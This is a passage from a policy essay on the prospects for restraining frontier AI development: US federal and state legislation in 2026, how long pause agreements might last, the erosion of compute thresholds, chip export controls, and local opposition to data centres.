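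The next attempt at preemption offered federal safety rules in return. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about their use. A document from Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would have required large developers to publish similar safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and allowed state attorneys general to enforce the standards.

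Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The draft would have kept much of what the three states already required, so Carson's objection is mainly about what they might require next. For three years, no state could have passed another SB 1047. But the preemption would then have expired, and the states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted again.

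In July, Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would still have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a more ambitious bill that would preempt state AI laws in exchange for letting the government block unsafe models and imposing a duty of care on developers, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

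State laws seem to have made these offers possible. When no state regulated frontier AI, developers that disliked regulation could be content with deadlock in Congress. Once several states did, deadlock meant complying with all their rules and any they passed later, which gave developers a reason to accept a federal law. The European Court of Justice made common product standards more attractive to governments in a similar way.

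Developers also have a reason to write that federal law themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could forestall stronger regulation later. Hashim adds that the draft would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. If that reading is right, the draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call a month later for government power over the pace of development.

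### The bills on the table in December 2026

Members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

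| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Binding safety standards, and power to block a release |
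| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
| Republican backers | None formally | None | One |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, set limits for companies on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs they use. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the president signed the bill, so a March 2027 signing would delay them until September 2028. At the pace of late 2026, several generations of models could appear before then.

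Other proposals concern shutting AI systems down or tracking them. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to suspend their most powerful systems and would allow three senior officials to step in if one of those systems was causing harm. The Stop Rogue AI Act, also bipartisan, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents.

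### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, and NBC News estimated a House majority of 259 to 176 (Stevenson 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). From January they will choose the committee chairs and control the agenda, so a frontier AI bill should be able to reach the House floor. The chairs will also be able to summon AI executives and demand documents without anyone else's consent.

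The filibuster and the president's veto remain. If every Democrat supports a bill, ending debate in the Senate still takes four Republican votes, and overriding a veto takes 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. In Krehbiel's terms, the median senator will be a Democrat, but the senators whose votes are pivotal for ending a filibuster and overriding a veto (the 41st and 34th, counting from those who want the least regulation) will probably both be Republicans.

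Getting 11 Republicans may not be much harder than getting four. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to attract four might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are in the ideological centre. Such a bill would be weaker, and it would still be 31 Republicans short in the House. Binder doubts that Democrats will abolish the filibuster, since that wouldn't get a bill past Trump.

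Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes AI legislation as unlikely to pass while Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, is in office. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass each year, as Republicans tried to do with preemption, so that Trump could not veto the rules without also vetoing everything else in the bill.

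The day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, was much more hopeful and expected a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing to pass in the first months of 2027. Hashim argues that the defeat will free Republicans to defy Trump, that AI companies will soften their opposition, and that Trump may respond to both. Another reason Trump might sign is that the MONITOR Act's approval system would, according to Hashim and colleagues, in effect formalise what the administration already does. But Trump could like having informal influence over releases and still refuse to let Congress turn it into a duty. Four Republican votes in the Senate look attainable, but Trump's signature matters more and is much harder to predict.

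### Which way the vetoes have worked

Veto points have stopped or weakened both proposals to regulate AI and proposals to prevent states from regulating it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul used her power to veto to get the strongest part of the RAISE Act removed. The Senate stopped the moratorium on state AI laws, and its 60-vote rule helped keep preemption out of the defence bill. The eleven stalled AI bills in Congress are weak evidence of a bias against restraint, because Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills introduced on any subject.

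It is better to compare the policies that the vetoes protected. Deadlock in Congress has left developers free to train more capable models, and it has also preserved state laws, which mainly require frontier developers to disclose information. Developers gain far more from this freedom than they lose by complying with the disclosure rules. So premise 4 holds up well, but premise 5 needs a small correction, because the American status quo is continued development with some duties, and vetoes protect those duties too.

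The record gives less support to the conclusion that dispersed authority makes restraint less likely, because vetoes have both protected restraint and blocked it. If the House majority of May 2025 could have set national AI policy alone, it would have suspended most of the state laws. The states that had acted by 2026 could do so because nobody in Washington controlled them or could assemble enough votes to overrule them. But if the California legislature could have acted without the governor, the state would have had a real safety condition on releases since 2025.

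### Whether transparency is restraint

A duty to publish a safety plan doesn't in itself limit development. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, so a developer that promises to stop at some threshold has to stop. But the developer chooses what to promise, and it can change its promises if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic dropped its old promise to pause almost two months after SB 53 took effect.

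Similarly, Kennedy's kill switch bill would have required developers to be able to stop a system, without saying when they must. SB 1047, the original RAISE Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all contain an actual restraint, because each could bar a developer from releasing a finished model. Only the SAFE AI Act and Sanders's ban would clearly restrict development itself.

Some advocates fear that companies will offer disclosure instead of limits. The fear is reasonable, since legislators who have just passed one AI law may feel they have dealt with the subject. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, also asked Congress to let states go further than any federal law.

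Disclosure can also make later restraint easier. Laws that require incident reports and outside audits can provide some of the information about rivals that conditional commitments depend on, without a private agreement among competitors. Legislators also need this information to set a meaningful threshold. But disclosure alone doesn't slow development, because an auditor may find that a developer has followed its plan exactly when that plan allows it to train the next model as fast as it can.

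## Why restraint has to be renewed

A binding limit on AI development would have to stay in force for as long as the danger lasted. But a model that one company builds this year will still exist next year, even if everybody has stopped development by then. Advocates of restraint who won the support of Congress or foreign governments would therefore have to keep it through later elections and changes in the technology.

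### What nobody can take back

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates four as reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspectors. These ratings are judgements, but the pattern is believable, because a government can change its mind about inspectors but nobody can make researchers forget a published method.

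Models are hard to withdraw because they can be copied easily. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The best open models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines. A developer that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to a rival government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Without that proof, governments would have to watch every cluster that could run the model, which is much harder than watching the few that could train it.

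A company can still withdraw a model that has never left its own servers, and its customers lose access at once, so the claim that capabilities are irreversible is strongest for published methods and weights that have spread.

### How long an agreement survives

Suppose six parties agree to stop, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all six are still in the agreement after ten years is 0.98^(6 × 10), or about 30 percent. A single party would have an 82 percent chance of staying that long. For there to be a 90 percent chance that all six stay for ten years, each one's yearly risk of leaving would have to fall to about 0.18 percent.

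Real exits are not independent. Suppose each party has a 1 percent yearly chance of leaving for its own reasons, and there is a 1 percent yearly chance that an event such as a war makes them all leave. Each is still about 2 percent likely to leave in a given year, but the agreement now has a 49 percent chance of lasting ten years. But about one breakdown in seven would be a total collapse, which would be harder to repair than one departure.

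A lapse also matters less if it is short. Suppose only one lapse in four lasts long enough for the party that left to build the forbidden system. The chance of getting through ten years without such a system then rises from 30 to 74 percent. The 74 percent is somewhat too high, because progress made during one lapse remains available in the next. If the system takes two years to build, four lapses of six months may be enough.

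The number of parties able to build the system can also grow. If there are six in the first five years and twelve in the next five, and each has the original 2 percent annual risk of leaving, the chance that nobody leaves in ten years falls to 16 percent. Nobody knows the true risks, so these figures only show how much the result depends on each assumption.

### Three agreements to stop

A commitment problem arises when parties would gain by making a promise now, but each knows the others will later have reasons to break it. Anthropic made a promise to pause and withdrew it less than two and a half years later. Governments have the same problem, and no court above them can enforce their promises.

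By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty, with no inspectors and no binding agreement. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though it didn't yet. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out dozens of tests within about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, which must have taken long preparation. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union did. President Kennedy said the following March that Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Even so, the three countries signed a treaty in August 1963 banning all but underground tests. This restored part of the restraint within two years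 of the lapse, but they kept what they had learned from the tests in between.

**The INF Treaty, 1987–2019.** The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and each sent inspectors to confirm that the other's were gone, but both still knew how to make new ones. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice in February 2019, partly because China had never been bound by the treaty and had many such missiles. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

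The moratorium on some recombinant DNA research began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them later as the danger came to look smaller. The pause had to last only about seven months, and scientists knew that a conference would then review it. Few laboratories had mastered the techniques and no company yet sold anything made with them, so scientists and companies gave up little by waiting.

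Of the three, the DNA pause is the most encouraging precedent for a short AI pause with a planned replacement. It is weak evidence about a pause lasting decades, for which the two nuclear cases are better guides.

Proposals for AI treaties also contain exit clauses. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) uses the "supreme interests" wording and makes withdrawal effective after six months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, has a 12-month withdrawal period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements it uses for comparison. A longer period gives the remaining members more time to change the departing country's mind or prepare, but it also makes joining less attractive, and a government in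 a hurry might ignore it.

A fixed expiry date with a vote on renewal is simpler, and everybody can verify that the date has arrived. But if developers are confident the vote will fail, they can use the last months to prepare, much as the Soviet Union evidently did before it resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. Faster progress afterwards would cancel some of the delay. Negotiators might have to limit preparations as well as training, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

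### How limits weaken when nobody leaves

An AI agreement can also fail even if every member obeys it. Most proposals limit the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a model, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's ability. Better algorithms then let developers train more capable models within the same limit, which loosens the rule and is an example of policy drift.

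Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the number of training operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is the number of training operations and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. At the frontier, b was rising by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual factor of e^(0.297/0.168).

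At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on three families of four models each, with results ranging from 1 to 50. A second method, which tracked the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, produced an estimate of about nine. Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60. The table shows how several of these rates would affect the ban on training runs above 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty.

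| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years to match a 10^26 model | Time until such a model fits under a 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

Chips get cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.6 million in two years, which many more organisations could afford.

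New evidence of this erosion came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, so a model can advance the frontier without meeting the law's definition of a frontier model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. At a sixfold yearly gain, that would offset about 15 months of progress, after which legislators would have to lower it again.

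In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, the first commenter called Kaplan's figures really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring chips, since unmonitored computing power might soon be enough for a dangerous model. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as its designers had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the most capable ones may still have used more than 10^26. This correction is fair, but it gives a pause only a little more time if efficiency keeps improving at close to the estimated rate.

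Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways: letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and adjusting an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the original computation.

One response is to limit results instead of computation. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. More efficient algorithms wouldn't loosen such a limit, because they also lower the loss. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure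 the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit on loss alone could therefore encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including tests of what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring.

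MIRI's draft treaty would address the cause of the erosion by restricting research on better algorithms. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so inspectors could interview many of them. This would be intrusive, and much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Limits on chips may also slow the erosion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power to test new ideas, and sometimes have to train large models to do so. Some past improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, helped large models much more than small ones, so a small hidden project may gain less than the average figures suggest. If a pause began with strict limits on chips, gains might therefore be slower than those in the table, although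 inspectors would still have to check the limits against new methods.

### Development has to be renewed too

Each generation of models also requires new money and new work. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company that stopped finding such sums would soon fall behind. Development therefore needs constant effort, just as restraint does.

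A pause needs every party to keep to it, while one developer is enough to keep advancing the frontier. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of giving up frontier work in any year. The chance that at least one is still doing it after ten years is 88 percent. If five parties to a pause each had the same independent yearly chance of leaving, the pause would have a 0.5 percent chance of surviving intact for ten years.

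This advantage depends on the developers being independent. If all five relied on the same investors and always gave up together, development would have a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years, the same as a pause whose five members always acted together. A financial crash could therefore stop development even though the failure of one company could not.

Knowledge can also disappear. In a 1995 article on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. If designers stopped work without training successors, a later generation might have to reinvent part of what they knew. Something like this happened on a small scale with Fogbank, a secret material in some American warheads. The Government Accountability Office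 reported in 2009 that the government had forgotten how to make it, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left. The government relearned how to make Fogbank after delays and considerable expense.

A long AI pause might cause people to lose some of the skill needed to train large models, since a huge training job surely involves many tricks that nobody has published. But that would take years, and it would affect building new models more than using old ones. Someone who could never have trained a model can still run a copy of it, and a copy that was good at AI research could supply some of the lost skill.

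### Temporary bans that stay

Some opponents of an AI pause worry instead that it would never end. They cite Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear reactors in March 2011, after the Fukushima accident. That summer its parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures by only a few months, to April 2023.

Germany is a weaker example than it looks because it had already adopted a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and had postponed the closures only in late 2010, so the moratorium moved it back towards a recent policy. Other temporary restrictions have ended, such as the US government's pause on funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, which began in October 2014 and was lifted in December 2017. People may also be more likely to remember bans that lasted than bans that ended quietly,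 so a few famous cases can't show how common either outcome is.

There are still reasons to expect an AI pause to last. If it could end only after somebody had shown that advanced AI was safe, it might continue for a very long time, because nobody knows how to show this. MIRI's conditions for lifting its proposed limits may include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems and an established consensus on methods, and governments could argue indefinitely about whether either existed. Developers may also accumulate better chips and ideas during the pause, so capabilities could jump when it ended. A longer pause might lead to a larger jump, which could make governments more nervous about ending the pause.

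Whether a pause lasts also depends on who can end it. A national law with no expiry date stays in force if legislators deadlock, whereas a treaty with an exit clause binds each member only until it decides to leave. The claim that restraint has to be renewed is therefore right about voluntary promises and most treaties but too strong for legislation, where mainly the threshold needs renewing.

A lasting national ban on frontier training would also protect a country much less than a ban on nuclear power does. Germany could close its reactors whatever France did, and each closure removed the risk of an accident at that plant. But a model built abroad could still harm a country with a training ban.

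## Whether building frontier AI needs other actors' consent

Premise 1 is that a capable developer can continue without others' consent. American developers can train a model without a licence, but they need other companies and officials to make it possible. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on chips that a Taiwanese company makes with Dutch machines, and most of the memory in them is South Korean. The data centres that house the chips need planning permission and a lot of electricity. Any of these suppliers and officials might refuse, so premise 1 is true only if they won't, or if the developer could manage without them.

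### What a training run depends on

xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. Its successor, Colossus 2, is several times as powerful. The table shows what such a system depends on. The comparisons with Chinese substitutes are from Epoch AI.

| Input | Main suppliers | What replacing them takes | Who could order a refusal |
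|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker | Older machines need more steps and waste more chips; a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely before 2030 | The Dutch government, and Washington through American parts |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan; Samsung and Intel are well behind | A redesign for another factory takes a year or more; a new factory costs over $10 billion and takes about four years | Taiwan, and Washington through American equipment |
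| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Chinese makers are two generations behind | South Korea and Washington |
| AI chips (accelerators) | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei in China | Months of rewriting software; Huawei's chips cost about 3.4 times as much for the same performance on paper | Washington, for exports |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and smaller firms | Weeks if another provider has spare chips, a year or more if it has to build | Washington, for some foreign customers |
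| Electricity | The local utility, or gas turbines on site | Often years for a large grid connection | State regulators, within limits |
| Building permits | Thousands of towns and counties | Another site, with months or years of delay | Local councils and voters |
| Capital | Technology companies, funds, banks, stock markets | Weeks or months to find new investors | Hardly anyone, except where regulators can block foreign investors |
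| Skilled staff | Thousands or tens of thousands of people | Months to hire from a rival, years to train | Nobody, though governments can refuse visas |

The early stages of chipmaking have the fewest suppliers, but a supplier's refusal at those stages takes the longest to stop a developer. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it has for as long as it could maintain them. A cloud provider, by contrast, can cut off a developer the same day.

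A developer needs every input to a training run, but only one willing supplier of each. Suppose there are nine inputs with one supplier each, and each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 37 percent. If each input has three suppliers, the developer is blocked only if all three suppliers of the same input refuse, which has about a 0.1 percent chance of happening.

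This assumes that the suppliers decide separately. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD compete, but they all have to obey American law. If Washington forbids sales to a Chinese company, none of the four can sell to it.

### When dependence becomes a veto

A supplier has an effective veto if it has the right and a reason to refuse, and its customer has no substitute. The Dutch government comes close to having one. It can deny ASML an export licence, nobody else makes EUV machines, and it has never let ASML send one to China. But it has no obvious reason to cut off the factories that make chips for American developers, since those factories are ASML's best customers. In Tsebelis's terms, the other players absorb its veto, because it would not block anything they all accept.

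Google rents AI chips to Anthropic and competes with its models, so it has a reason to refuse to supply it. But Google earns money from the rentals and owns part of Anthropic, which also uses chips from Amazon and Nvidia. American electric utilities often can't refuse, because they generally have to serve customers in their area, though they can make a large customer wait or pay for new lines. In Memphis, xAI supplemented grid power with gas turbines, and in July 2025 the county gave it a permit for 15 of them.

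Suppliers that profit from AI tend to sell to developers. When they can't make enough, they raise prices or serve some customers before others. A developer that loses the bidding for chips may have to train a smaller model, but the winner can then train a larger one. A shortage limits total progress, but a supplier's choice between bidders mostly affects which developer is ahead.

### American export controls on chips

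The United States has used the chip bottleneck against China since 2022, with help from allies such as the Netherlands. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its controls, then loosened them after President Trump met Xi Jinping in 2025. From January 2026, officials could license exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful older chip, case by case. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them.

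Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to China even though the US had approved the sales, and it left such sales out of its forecast (Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, didn't explain the decision. If Nvidia chose this itself, it would count against the idea that suppliers rarely refuse sales their own government allows. But the refusal may have come from the buyers' government. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh, citing The New York Times, says that Beijing had been blocking imports of Nvidia's chips to make companies buy Chinese ones (Parekh (2026), in *AI*).

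Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop this with a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless they are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to work for designers that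 the US government hasn't approved.

Very few people had to agree to the rule. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law to skip the usual public notice and comment. The rule took effect three days after officials announced it, without a vote in Congress or the consent of the five countries.

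A government that can restrict exports this easily can also lift the restrictions easily. The same rule formally repealed a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration had published in January 2025 but nobody had enforced. Veto player theory predicts such easy reversals when one actor controls a policy.

### How far the controls have held China back

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Since Huawei's chips are also weaker, they will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese makers are likely to supply in 2028, its output would reach only about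 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also studied a single large site, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it probably held. They concluded that the chips in operation had about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

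Comparing two sites exaggerates the gap in computing power between the US and China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage at about nine to one, while Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. These ratios are smaller than the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output partly because China also has many Nvidia chips.

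The controls don't make large training runs impossible in China, because seven percent of Colossus 2 is still a lot of computing power. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 81,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations. Huawei's chips would probably take longer, because their software is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a shortage hurts even a developer that has enough for one training run.

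Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have ended up in China. In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

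Renting chips may have mattered more than smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives an estimate that China has remote access to foreign chips equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. The true figure is very uncertain because cloud providers don't publish it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million.

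Moonshot shows how much a follower can depend on this access. Parekh, citing The Information, says the vast majority of the Nvidia chips Moonshot used were in data centres outside China and were vital for training its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best public American models in December. The November rule came too late to affect that result, so its effect on the gap isn't yet known.

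Some evidence suggests that losing access to American inputs would slow Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes a delay in one DeepSeek model to its use of Huawei chips. Parekh reports that in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap with American models could grow to nine months, from between three and six. Their estimate concerned losing access not to chips but to the outputs of leading American models, which Chinese developers use to train their own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that relaxing chip controls to allow exports of three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029.

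Using a bottleneck can also provoke retaliation. SemiAnalysis quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explaining that the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of important materials. Washington accepts the risk of retaliation because it wants to slow a rival. It has shown no wish to cut off American developers, and the controls help them by weakening their foreign competitors.

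### Local votes on data centres

Local opposition to data centres is a better example of dispersed authority obstructing developers. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the industry lost 40 of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters limited data centres in 46 of the 47 measures decided that year up to 13 November.

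According to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), voters were mainly worried about electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports anger over pollution. These concerns give a town a reason to refuse a data centre, but most of them would disappear if the company built elsewhere. A developer might also win some towns over by paying for its own power supply.

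There seems to be no public count of how many projects these votes stopped for good and how many moved. The measures vary a lot in strength. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a December vote on a moratorium of only 180 days. Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on banning data centres that need 25 megawatts or more, in response to a project that still lacked planning approval. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the question was whether the city could issue up to $55 billion in bonds for one company's data centre projects. A defeat there would remove a source of finance but wouldn't directly forbid construction.

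A company that needs one site can usually find it despite many refusals. If 20 communities have suitable sites and each has an independent 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is 88 percent. But if the industry needs five of those sites, its chance of getting them is 4 percent. Local vetoes can slow the growth of the whole industry even when they can't stop a determined developer. They would have more effect if refusals spread from one community to another, as November's results suggest they might.

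Even then, most of the effect would come later. The votes mainly concern new construction, so developers can keep training models in their existing data centres. A large American company can also build abroad, with some delay. If compute doubles every six months and local opposition stretches this to nine, the industry has four times as much compute after 18 months instead of eight. This is a real slowdown, although hardly any of the voters were trying to control the pace of AI.

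### Investors and employees

Developers need far more money than most companies can earn at their stage. A financial crash could force several laboratories to cut back at once, but a single investor who refuses over safety concerns can be replaced by another. Existing shareholders also lose money if the company slows down while its rivals don't.

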